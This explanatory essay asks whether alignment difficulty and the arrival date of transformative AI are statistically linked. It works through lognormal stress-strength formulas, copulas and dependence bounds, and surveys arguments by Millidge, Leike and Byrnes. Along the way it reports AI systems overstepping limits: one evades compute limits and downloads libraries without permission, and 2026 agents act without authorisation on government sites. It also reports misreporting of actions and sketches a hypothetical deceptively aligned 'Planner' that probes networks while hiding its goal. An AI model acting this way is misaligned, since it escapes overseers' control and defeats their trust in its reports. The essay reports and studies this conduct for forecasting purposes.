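# Are alignment difficulty and the arrival date of transformative AI statistically linked?

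## What it means for alignment difficulty and arrival date to be linked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it will be to make such a system do what people want. The two are linked if knowing the arrival date would change a forecaster's estimate of the difficulty. In that case, the forecaster can't safely estimate them separately and combine the probabilities as if they were unrelated. They may be linked because AI that arrives in three years may be a different kind of system from AI that arrives in thirty.

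### The terms

In 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to specify which future systems the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had in mind. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that the related terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do. A very capable system that nobody dares to use would therefore not yet be transformative. Many writers on the subject still use the term AGI, and the difference is small for most of their arguments.

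*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarizes the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. It argues that this problem cannot be solved once and for all, because alignment depends on the changing surroundings in which an AI works.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives. Someone with a short timeline puts most of the probability on the next few years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it can be fast or slow. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) starts by separating timelines from takeoff speed, because a discussion of when AI will arrive easily turns into one about how fast takeoff will be.

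### A scale of difficulty

Opinions on how hard alignment will be range from trivial to impossible. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew this range as a line marked with familiar undertakings, including the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the line into ten steps, each defined by a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI.

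Level 2 is one of the easy levels. If it is correct, alignment requires only the diligent use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training strengthens the answers they prefer. The main remaining risk is carelessness. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), gives a real example of the failures to expect at the easy end of the scale. An AI system built to do research on its own tried to get around the limits on its computing time and to download software libraries without permission. Its objective rewarded completed research and did not mention resources. The system did not hide what it was doing, and its overseers noticed. The article compares the fix to ordinary debugging.

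By level 6, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. A system may have acquired a long-term goal in training and may behave well because that serves the goal, so even perfect feedback on its behaviour would leave the goal in place. Overseers then need interpretability tools, which examine what is happening inside the model. The article illustrates this level with an imaginary factory scheduler, Planner, which produces excellent schedules while probing the factory's network for a weakness. It passes up small gains until it is certain to succeed.

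At level 8, alignment is hard because AI goes through a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities grow so suddenly that the methods that worked on weaker systems fail, and the new system is too dangerous to experiment on. Researchers would need to understand in advance how AI generalises from its training. At level 9, they would have to give up deep learning, the technique behind all of today's leading models, and at level 10 alignment is impossible in principle.

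The levels rank difficulties but don't measure the distance between them, and Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The scale also rates transformative AI, which may be harder to align than anything that exists now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. The 2024 follow-up article reported no known failures at level 4 or above outside deliberate experiments. That claim has since become harder to make. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found new models from Anthropic and OpenAI acting on the internet without authorisation, in ways that may have been deceptive.

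Calculations need a measure of difficulty in years, because an ordered list of techniques can't be used for arithmetic. Time needed, or D, is the number of years of alignment work, at the expected pace, before anyone could build transformative AI safely. Time available, or T, is the number of years from now until transformative AI arrives. D assumes that the work can be finished, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* disputes, but finishing need not mean solving alignment for all time. Martin reports that Jan Leike and others think it would be enough to align a system that can take over alignment research.

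### Independence, and dependence in either direction

Alignment difficulty and the arrival date of transformative AI are statistically dependent, from a person's point of view, if learning the arrival year for certain would change that person's estimate of the difficulty. Otherwise they are independent.

Dependence is positive when late arrival goes with hard alignment, so that an early date is a sign of easier alignment. It is negative when early arrival goes with hard alignment. Take a person who gives a 50% chance that alignment lies above level 5 and who then learns that AI will arrive within four years. Under independence the figure stays at 50%. Under positive dependence it drops, perhaps to 35%, and under negative dependence it rises, perhaps to 65%. (The numbers are invented; only the direction matters, though a slope b, the percentage by which median time needed rises when the arrival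 date moves 1% later, can express the strength.)

A link between alignment difficulty and arrival date is a dependence between two things a person is unsure of. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* observes that once an AI system's design, tasks and training feedback are fixed, whether it will do those tasks as intended is a matter of logical necessity. Probability still applies because nobody knows the answer, or which design will be the first to produce transformative AI. Two people with the same facts can disagree about whether the link is positive or negative because they have different views of how AI works.

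The arrival date matters even if D and T are independent, because arrival ten years sooner leaves ten fewer years for alignment work. The chance of being ready by a given date is different from the difficulty expected at that date, and the two can move in opposite directions.

### Difficulty with and without the deadline

Much disagreement about the link comes from two uses of the word "difficulty". Intrinsic difficulty is how much work it takes to align a given kind of AI, regardless of how much time is available. Difficulty in practice is how hard it is to succeed given deadlines, competition and institutions as well. Almost everyone would agree that difficulty in practice depends on the arrival date. A researcher who expects alignment to be easy would probably lose that confidence on learning that transformative AI was less than two years away, even though their estimate of the work required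 had not changed.

Martin's scale is meant to measure intrinsic difficulty. A footnote restricts it to technical alignment, as opposed to the whole problem of surviving advanced AI. The follow-up article likewise excludes cases where companies knowingly hand decisions to systems with crude goals because their rivals are doing the same. This can happen at any level of the scale.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of alignment separately from the arrival date. It measures work in person-years, putting steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.3 to 3.7 million. Alignment research so far comes to somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle value near 10,000. If the field is 10% to 20% done, which is the article's guess, the whole job comes to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. These figures are weak because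 most of the inputs are language model estimates that differed severalfold. But the article is right to estimate the size of the job before considering whether the field will finish in time. Its answer to that second question ("Very likely not") depends on an assumed arrival date and on how fast the field is growing.

Intrinsic difficulty may still be linked to other variables, such as takeoff speed, even after we separate it from practical difficulty. A fast takeoff adds practical difficulty because it leaves less time to react. But many people expect a fast takeoff because they expect a sudden jump in ability, and they think the same jump will break today's alignment methods. One belief about how intelligence works therefore supports both a fast takeoff and high intrinsic difficulty. A fast takeoff could still occur without high intrinsic difficulty, for instance if AI systems become useful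 for alignment research before the jump. A link with takeoff speed also does not imply a similar link with arrival date.

Mixing the two kinds can mislead. *Understanding how hard alignment is* proposes to measure difficulty as the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if it held off until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the number of years it will take to build AGI in the world as it is. Suppose the careful route takes thirty years. The ratio is then 3 if AGI is ten years away and 1 if AGI is thirty years away, although the work is the same. On this measure, short timelines go with high difficulty by definition, so we learn nothing new by finding the link in such figures.

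The ratio can even move in the opposite direction from the amount of work required. Suppose the careful route takes twenty years if AGI is ten years away and thirty years if it is thirty years away. Earlier arrival then goes with less work, which is positive dependence, yet the ratio falls from 2 to 1 as the arrival date gets later. The ratio is a good measure of whether alignment will be late, but it cannot serve as evidence on whether difficulty and date are linked.

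The revised scale in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* has a milder version of this problem. It makes difficulty depend partly on how powerful the protective tasks are that aligned AI must perform, from automating cyber defence to building self-replicating nanotechnology. The more one fears unaligned systems in other hands, the more powerful those tasks must be. Anyone who thinks short timelines mean fiercer competition could therefore count that competition as greater alignment difficulty.

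### Three ways a link can arise

A genuine link can come from a common cause that influences both date and difficulty. The obvious candidate is the paradigm, or broad way of building AI, that first produces transformative AI. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that agents assembled from language models, whose reasoning is partly visible, might be more manageable than systems trained end to end toward a single goal. It also suggests that new paradigms with different alignment problems become plausible if AGI is not very near. If the later paradigms are harder to align, the dependence is positive, meaning that later arrival goes with greater difficulty. The dependence could also be negative. If intelligence turns out to have a simple core that somebody could find quickly, early arrival might bring the more dangerous kind of machine.

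A link can also arise because the arrival date affects the alignment problem. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Adam Jermyn argued that timelines are a useful guide to which architecture comes first. The reply was that the two are correlated, but that the architecture affects the date, not the reverse. Jermyn countered that if humanity lost the ability to make computer chips tomorrow, AI would come much later, and in the added years researchers might discover designs that need far less computation and look nothing like today's. The delay could then change what kind of AI needs to be aligned. johnswentworth had already granted the narrower point that the time until the current architecture succeeds helps determine whether another overtakes it.

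Finally, alignment difficulty can affect the arrival date, because developers may delay a system they cannot align. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes planning for this, with a project that would keep measuring how hard alignment is proving and halt if it was not on track. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes how delay could happen without a plan, if companies kept unreliable systems off important work out of self-interest and left some tasks to humans. If humans kept a quarter of tasks, and more automated work could do little to make up for the shortage of human work, the paper finds it quite plausible that growth would never become explosive, meaning 30% a year or more. It rates that outcome unlikely overall. But transformative AI is defined by its effects, so even a temporary limit on use would delay its arrival.

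OpenAI provided several examples in 2026. In August, Liu reports, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release and left its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents this as an example of safeguards guiding the pace of development. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, after agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and promised to resume only with additional safeguards in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Tests had shown the model going further than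 users had told it to and then misreporting its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

So the mechanism exists, but its effect on the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain. A pause at one company delays that date only if no rival gets there first, and Liu notes that outsiders can hardly tell a pause for safety from a disappointing training run. There is also pressure in the other direction. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this to push developers toward giving AI systems more autonomy. Alignment problems also cause delays only when people can see them. A failure like Planner's at level 6 would pass the tests, so it would not lead to a delay.

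Which of these mechanisms links the two matters to anyone who might change the date. If hard alignment delays AI, an early date is evidence that alignment is easier, but a government that doubled research spending to bring the date forward would not make it easier. The same is true if a common cause links them, as long as the extra spending does not change which paradigm produces transformative AI. Changing the date changes the difficulty only if the date itself affects how hard alignment is.

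There are three views on whether the two are linked. The first is that early arrival suggests easier alignment, because AI that comes soon will probably resemble today's language models, which have so far been fairly tractable. The second is that early arrival makes alignment harder, because it leaves research and institutions less time to develop. The third is that difficulty does not depend on the date, because the hard part is controlling something more capable than people, whenever it is built.

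## How an assumed correlation changes the chance of being ready in time

The three views disagree on the sign of the correlation, and the sign affects how likely alignment work is to finish before transformative AI arrives. If early arrival goes with easy alignment, the overall chance of being ready may, surprisingly, be lower than if the two were unrelated.

Few people have tried to calculate the chance that alignment will be solved before AGI arrives. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their forecasts for AGI, then tried to do the same for solving alignment. Very few of them had ever worked out a date for alignment, and those few put it at about 2037. *Safety timelines*, an article about the meeting, turns that answer into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It then compares random dates from this curve with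 random dates from the AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Alignment came first in 58.73% of the pairs. A commenter objected that drawing the dates separately treats them as independent, which is very unlikely to be right. The reply accepted that the two timelines could affect each other in many ways and defended the figure only as an illustration.

### The formula

Alignment is ready in time if D, the time needed, is at most T, the time available. The probability of this is similar to what engineers call stress-strength reliability, which *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) defines as the probability that a system's strength exceeds the stress on it. Here T corresponds to strength and D to stress.

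The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is a convenient choice for both waiting times and working times because neither can be negative. It also treats errors as multiplicative, so a job with a median of ten years is as likely to take more than twenty as less than five. *Bivariate Lognormal Probability Distribution* (Thoimopoulos and Longinow, 1984) uses the distribution for correlated loads and resistances.

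Five numbers then describe a forecaster's beliefs. The means of the logs, μT and μD, fix the two medians. The standard deviations of the logs, σT and σD, express how unsure the forecaster is about each. The correlation between the logs, ρ, runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when late arrival goes with hard alignment. The chance of being ready is

P(D ≤ T) = Φ( (μT − μD) / √(σT² + σD² − 2ρσTσD) )

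The formula follows because D is at most T exactly when log T minus log D is zero or more. If the two logs are jointly normal, their difference is also normal, with the top of the fraction as its mean and the bottom as its standard deviation. Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. Goswami and Seal (2025) derive a more general version, with several correlated quantities on each side, in *Stress-Strength Reliability Under Multivariate Log-Normal Setup and Its Application*.

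The correlation ρ appears only in the last term under the square root. When ρ is positive, D and T tend to rise and fall together, so the gap between them varies less; a negative ρ makes it vary more. The average gap on the log scale doesn't depend on ρ.

D has to mean the time until alignment actually works, which may be later than when researchers believe it works. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that the problem is hard as much because mistakes are lethal as because time is short. Astronomers found the right theory of how the planets move only after agreeing on a wrong one for centuries. If alignment researchers made the same kind of error, they would think they had met the deadline when they hadn't.

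### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster's median is 8 years for the time available and 16 years for the time needed, with σT at 0.8 and σD at 1.2. The forecaster then gives roughly a two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives between 3.6 and 18 years from now, and the same chance that alignment needs between 5 and 53 years.

Under independence, the numerator is log 8 minus log 16, or −0.69, and the denominator is the square root of 0.64 + 1.44, or 1.44. Alignment is on average 0.48 standard deviations short, and the chance of success is about 32%. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the denominator to 1.06, which leaves alignment 0.65 standard deviations short and lowers the chance to 26%. A correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 17%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it from 32% to 35%.

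A simpler example shows why. Suppose AI will arrive in either 4 or 16 years, alignment will take either 8 or 32 years, and the two possibilities are equally likely in each case. Alignment is finished in time only if it takes 8 years and AI arrives in 16. If the two are independent, the chance of this is 25%. If early arrival always goes with easy alignment, the chance is zero, because AI arrives in 4 years when the work needs 8, or in 16 when it needs 32. If early arrival always goes with hard alignment, the chance is 50%.

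The same effect is weaker in the lognormal example. Worlds in which AI takes more than 8 years and alignment takes less than 16 make up 25% of the total under independence, 17% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% at 0.8. A higher correlation also produces more worlds where AI is early and alignment is easy, but in many of those alignment still isn't ready in time, because even when it is easier than expected it can take longer than four or five years.

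These results depend on the median time needed for alignment being longer than the median time available. If the medians are swapped, so that 16 years are available and 8 are needed, the chances of being ready in time are 65%, 68%, 74% and 83% for correlations of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Failure now requires early AI combined with hard alignment, and a positive correlation makes that combination rarer. If the medians are equal, the chance is exactly 50% at every correlation. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) finds the same for another family of distributions, so this result isn't peculiar to the lognormal.

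In this model, a positive correlation makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The 58.73% in *Safety timelines* is above one half, so adding a positive correlation would probably have raised it. A positive correlation raises the chance of being ready in time if that was already the more likely outcome, and lowers it if being late was more likely.

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of being ready directly, without combining two distributions. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, the site's forecasters gave only a 10% chance that people would consider the control problem solved before the first AGI. (The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI in check.) In autumn 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before "weak" AGI, a lower bar that they expected AI to clear in 2028. A direct forecast already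 includes whatever dependence the forecaster believes in, and it can serve as a check. Anyone who accepted the medians and spreads of the worked example and also gave a 10% chance of success would have to accept a correlation of about 0.93. If that seems far too high, one of the other numbers must be wrong. A correlation also can't move the chance from one side of 50% to the other in this model, so it doesn't explain why the 2022 forecast was so far below 58.73%. The difference more likely comes from how long people expected the work to take and what they would accept as a solution.

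### The chance for a given arrival date

The overall chance of being ready in time is an average over all arrival dates. Someone who learns the date needs the chance of success given that date, and the correlation can move that chance in the opposite direction from the overall one.

The calculation starts from the best estimate of D once T is known. If log T turns out one standard deviation above its mean, the forecaster should expect log D to be ρ standard deviations above its own mean. In log units, a rise of σT in one goes with an expected rise of ρσD in the other, so the slope of the line is

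b = ρσD / σT

On a log scale, a slope of b means that if the time until AI arrives is 1% longer, the median time needed is about b% longer. In the example, b is 1.5 times the correlation, and the median time needed if AI arrives in t years is 16 × (t/8)ᵇ years. With a correlation of 0.5, b is 0.75, so the median is 9.5 years if AI arrives in 4 years and 27 years if it arrives in 16.

Knowing the date also leaves the forecaster less unsure about D. The standard deviation of its log falls from σD to σD√(1 − ρ²). With both adjustments made, the chance of success for arrival in t years is

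P(D ≤ t, given T = t) = Φ( [(1 − b) log t + bμT − μD] / (σD√(1 − ρ²)) )

The table shows the results for the worked example.

| Correlation ρ | Slope b | Overall chance | Chance if AI arrives in 4 years | Chance if AI arrives in 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 35% | 3% | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 26% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 17% | 22% | 12% |

A positive correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of success at the early date from 12% to 20%. It lowers the overall chance of success, however, because it cuts the chance at the late date from 50% to 31%, and most of the successes came from late arrival. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the link is good news, both with correct arithmetic, if one is thinking of the next four years and the other of the whole distribution.

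Even with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success is lower with early arrival (20%) than with late arrival (31%). The date enters the formula only through (1 − b) log t, so a later date improves the chance if b is below 1 and reduces it if b is above 1. Halving the time available from 8 years to 4 reduces the median time needed from 16 years to 9.5, so the median rises from 2 to 2.4 times the time available. When b is 1.2, the median time needed drops to 7 years, or 1.7 times the time available, and early arrival gives the better chance.

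This condition is hard to meet. In the example, it requires a correlation above 0.67. At exactly 0.67, the chance of being ready is 22% whatever the date. If a forecaster is at least as unsure about the date as about the difficulty, on the log scale, no correlation can make b greater than 1. Someone can therefore believe that AI will be much easier to align if it comes soon and still have good reason to hope that it comes late. The same formula can help interpret forecasts of risk by arrival date, such as those in a 2022 Metaculus question about how the danger from AGI varies with the year it appears. Lower risk at later dates is compatible with alignment being harder at those dates.

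If transformative AI arrives very early, a higher correlation raises the chance of being ready only up to a point. With AI four years away, the chance peaks at 22% near a correlation of 0.75. It then falls, because alignment is expected to take longer than four years and less uncertainty about its difficulty leaves less chance that it will be done sooner. At a correlation of 1, alignment would be certain to take 5.7 years, so the chance would be zero.

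The slope also matters to people who plan for worlds in which they can succeed. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* suggests planning around the arrival date in futures where alignment succeeds, which may be later than the date a person expects overall. Its author thinks that in more than 80% of those futures, people will have gained more than five years by holding off on AGI or by using a limited AGI to negotiate a delay. The worked example can produce a similar shift without deliberate delay. Under independence, the geometric mean arrival time among successes is 13 years, compared with 8 for all worlds. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 10 years, but at 0.8, where b exceeds 1, it is only 6, so a planner who believed in such a strong link should concentrate on early arrival.

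The chances in the table don't apply if someone changes the arrival date. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 because the kind of AI that arrives first affects both the arrival date and the difficulty of alignment. In a world where AI would have arrived in 16 years, the median time needed for alignment is 37 years. If a crash programme brought the same kind of AI forward to 4 years, the median would still be 37 years, and the chance of finishing in time would be about 0.1%. The table's 22% applies to worlds where AI would have arrived in 4 years without such a programme.

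### When the form of the dependence is unknown

Nobody has measured the correlation ρ, so an obvious precaution is to try the whole range. With the separate distributions in the worked example, a correlation of +1 gives a 4% chance of success and a correlation of −1 gives 36%. The chance may still fall outside the range between these two figures.

A single correlation cannot always capture how two quantities depend on each other. A copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, describes the dependence fully. Abe Sklar published a theorem in 1959 showing that every joint distribution can be split into its separate distributions and a copula. An analyst can therefore change the dependence while keeping the separate distributions fixed, as Clemen and Reilly did for two quantities with quite different distributions in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk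 Analysis* (1999). The formula for P(D ≤ T) assumes the copula of a joint normal distribution. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure for normal distributions and their close relatives, which is why it works for the logs of T and D here. It would work poorly if, for example, there were two routes to transformative AI, one early and easy and the other late and hard, because the outcomes would then form two separate clusters.

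Mathematicians have worked out how low or high the chance of being ready in time can be if the dependence can take any form. The question goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, and G. D. Makarov published an answer in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, correct some mistakes in the later literature and give the best possible bounds for the difference between two quantities. In the worked example, their result allows any chance of success from about 0.7% to 69%.

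The upper bound comes from comparing the two forecasts at 16.4 years. The forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that AI arrives within that time and only a 51% chance that alignment is finished within it. So however the two are related, there is at least a 31% chance that AI arrives by then and alignment takes longer, which leaves at most a 69% chance of being ready in time. The same comparison at 1.3 years gives the lower bound. Alignment has a 1.8% chance of taking less than that and AI has a 1.1% chance of arriving by then, so there is at least a 0.7% chance that alignment is finished first.

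The chance of being ready in time reaches 69% only if the 31% of worlds where AI comes soonest are also the 31% where alignment is hardest, and if difficulty in the other worlds rises with the arrival date without exceeding the time available. In this odd pattern, the link is negative in one part of the range and positive in another. Nobody has proposed exactly this, but mixing the two signs isn't absurd. A very early arrival might leave no time for institutions to form, while among later dates each further delay might mean a less familiar kind of AI.

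*Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* (2006) argues that trying out different correlations, even up to +1 and −1, can't reveal the full range of possible results. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues list common myths about dependence, several of which apply here. They object to assuming independence just because there is no evidence either way, and they show that zero correlation is a much weaker claim than independence. In one calculation, they bounded the sum of two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. Almost all of the uncertainty remained after they specified that the numbers were uncorrelated. In another example, knowing only that the dependence was positive didn't narrow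 the result much either. This is discouraging for the debate about AI, because most of the arguments are about whether the dependence is positive or negative.

The bounds are still too wide to be a sensible forecast because they count every pattern of dependence equally, including patterns with no known mechanism. They are most useful as a reason to describe the mechanism first and then choose a form of dependence that fits it.

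Another limit of the lognormal is that, with any copula, it implies alignment work will eventually finish. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible, regardless of when transformative AI arrives, would need to multiply every chance of success in the table by 0.9.

### When the separate distributions should change too

Every comparison so far changes the correlation and holds the separate distributions of T and D fixed. This is the right way to isolate the effect of dependence, but a person who changes their mind often changes those distributions too.

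If the distribution of D is fixed, a positive correlation that makes alignment easier at early dates must also make it harder at late ones. Few people who argue for a positive link intend to claim the latter. Usually they have learned something encouraging about today's systems but nothing in particular about the systems of the 2040s.

The forecaster who started with independence, a median of 16 years needed at every date, and a 32% chance of success might conclude from evidence about language models that the slope is 0.75, while still estimating a median of 16 years needed if AI arrives in 16 years. The median time needed then becomes 9.5 years if AI arrives in 8 years and 5.7 if it arrives in 4. The correlation is 0.5 and σD is still 1.2, as in the third row of the table, but the overall chance of success rises to 43%, compared with 26% in the table, because the overall median for D has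 fallen from 16 years to 9.5.

The same applies to a negative link. If a forecaster becomes convinced that haste makes alignment harder, but leaves the estimate for 16 years unchanged, the chance of success is 24%. Holding the distribution of D fixed would instead give 35%, which is higher than under independence. It would be strange for the chance of success to rise because early arrival turned out to be more dangerous than it seemed.

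So the finding that a positive link lowers the total chance of being ready in time applies to someone who is confident about the overall distribution of difficulty and is only deciding how to divide it among the arrival dates. Someone with new evidence about one kind of AI should first revise the difficulty estimate for the dates when that kind would arrive, then use the revised estimates to recalculate the overall distribution.

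Many estimates of difficulty already assume a date, which makes this easy to get wrong. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that the field is 10–20% done and assumes that total work to date will grow by about 20% a year. At that rate, the field would be 25–50% done in five years and would finish 9 to 13 years from now. The author judged how much is done by reviewing progress on language models, and hopes for at least five years before AGI. The midpoint of 11 years is therefore best read as the time needed if AI arrives in about five years, rather than as an average over all possible arrival dates.

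With a slope of 0.75 and a median arrival time of 8 years, a forecaster who expects to need 11 years of work if AI is five years away should enter an overall median of almost 16 years. Entering 11 instead would give a 38% chance of success, when the correct figure under these assumptions is 26%. If the forecaster then asked about AI arriving in five years, the model would apply the discount for early arrival a second time, lowering the time needed from 11 years to 7.7 and raising the chance of success from 22% to 34%.

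## The view that early arrival points to easier alignment

The case for positive dependence between arrival date and difficulty rests on a guess about which kind of AI will become transformative first. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, it will probably be a scaled-up language model, because nobody will have had time to bring anything very different to the same level. Language models have so far proved easier to align than the systems researchers used to worry about. If transformative AI takes decades, the most likely reason is that language models fell short and were overtaken by another kind of system, which may lack whatever made them manageable. An early date would therefore suggest that alignment is intrinsically easier, even though it leaves less time for the work.

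Beren Millidge made most of this argument in *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023). Millidge expected near-term AGI to be a very large deep learning model that first learns to predict text, images and other data, then practises a wide range of tasks by reinforcement learning. Such prediction is myopic, meaning that training corrects each guess without regard to its consequences. Millidge thought such models were resistant to inner alignment failures, in which a system picks up goals its developers did not intend. Aligning them looked "fairly straightforward" to Millidge, who saw a good chance that ordinary research would succeed within ten years.

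### Why early AI would probably be a language model

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the current leading companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like today's. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have taken the lead, possibly after a slump in which current methods reached their limits. The later scenarios therefore include worlds where language models weren't enough, which the 2027 scenario almost entirely excludes.

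This inference weakens quickly for later arrival dates. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects language models to fall short of transformative AI, wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that people who agreed with him could rule out 2023 and probably 2024, but could not confidently rule out the next 10 or 20 years. He considers that more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today. He also thinks a better algorithm might need no more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and possibly far less, in which case a new paradigm would not require a long build-up of hardware first.

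Steady progress in language models doesn't show which route will lead to transformative AI, either. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the article saying that he stood by it but regretted using the word "plateau". Chess engines get better every year without getting any closer to being able to take over the world, and language models might likewise keep improving at some things while lacking others that transformative AI needs.

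An early date is weaker evidence that transformative AI will be built on language models now than it was when Millidge wrote, because AI's help with research could speed up the search for a new paradigm. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's coding agent was already writing almost all of the research code.

### What language models pick up from human text

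Leike made the best-known version of the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), when he led alignment work at OpenAI. He wrote that a few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch in a wide range of games. Such an agent would pursue a simple goal, such as surviving or winning, and would know little about human values, so aligning it would take a lot of effort.

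Leike developed the contrast in the interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023). He said that an agent trained on Universe, a collection of games and other environments, might become very clever without understanding language, morality or what people care about. A language model, by contrast, can explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, and a fairly small amount of further training changes its behaviour a great deal. Forethought similarly compares the current paradigm with AI that learns from scratch to win at the strategy game StarCraft, and concludes that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe".

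*How hard a problem is alignment?* finds that several older fears about AI hardly apply to language models. One was that human values are too complicated to write down. Its rough guess is that a passable description would take about a gigabyte, which is far too much for a programmer to write into a reward function by hand but easy for a model trained on most of the internet to learn. Another fear was that an AI might form concepts so alien that nobody could explain to it what a diamond or a box was, but a system that learned from human writing starts with human concepts. Language models have even turned out to be too easy to steer, since a well-chosen prompt can replace one persona with another, which helps attackers as well as overseers.

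Leike also had experimental grounds for optimism. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, to those of the original GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model was about a hundred times smaller. He granted that the technique would not align a superintelligence. But he argued that failing to align the systems of the day should have made everyone more pessimistic, so succeeding was some reason for optimism. The reasoning is sound, and it applies most strongly to systems that resemble the ones he tested. If transformative AI comes soon, those systems are the most likely to produce it, so his evidence links early arrival to easier alignment.

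In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger goes further about at least one existing model, though he remains very worried about later systems. He thinks it would be a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want on full reflection and what a median human would want.

A reader of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022), a forum page where Leike linked to his article, agreed that the move from game-playing agents to language models was good for alignment, but argued that models must not learn all human values from text, because developers would then not need human feedback afterwards. The reader added that it is unclear how anyone would find out which values are missing. Another reader answered that the model may contain all of them but express them haphazardly. Developers would then use human feedback for the easier task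 of selecting a few good characters and keeping them stable.

Resting the case on what language models know has a weakness. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that a later kind of AI could contain a language model or consult one as a tool, and so have the same knowledge of human values. If that knowledge were the whole advantage, forecasters could infer very little from the arrival date. The article also accepts that the danger of extinction comes from AI that doesn't care what people want, rather than from AI that doesn't understand it. A strong positive link therefore requires language models to have some good behavioural tendency that a later AI couldn't get just by containing or consulting one.

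### Why a brain-like successor would be harder to align

Byrnes has worked out what that tendency might be. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that a new paradigm will copy the learning methods of the human brain. He classes it as reinforcement learning in which an agent builds a model of the world, makes plans and prefers those it expects to earn reward. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a 2019 agent of the same type. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he notes that prominent AI researchers occasionally propose such agents too, usually adding that they know roughly how to align them, which he strongly disputes.

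His argument depends on where an AI system's abilities come from. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model is given text in which the next letter is "a" and learns to produce "a" in that context, so an observation directly becomes a behaviour. People have no such mechanism and imitate others only when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding after an admired friend does and lose interest after an enemy does.

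Byrnes uses some half-invented numbers to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Before any training, the chance that a model writes a correct answer to a hard proof question might be 1 in 10⁵⁰. After pretraining it might be 0.1%, after human feedback 1%, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers 30%. On these numbers, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten in improvement, and later training mostly selects among patterns the model already has. This way of counting favours pretraining, because the last step adds fewer than two factors of ten but still turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. Byrnes warns that pretraining may stop supplying most of the ability as developers do more reinforcement learning.

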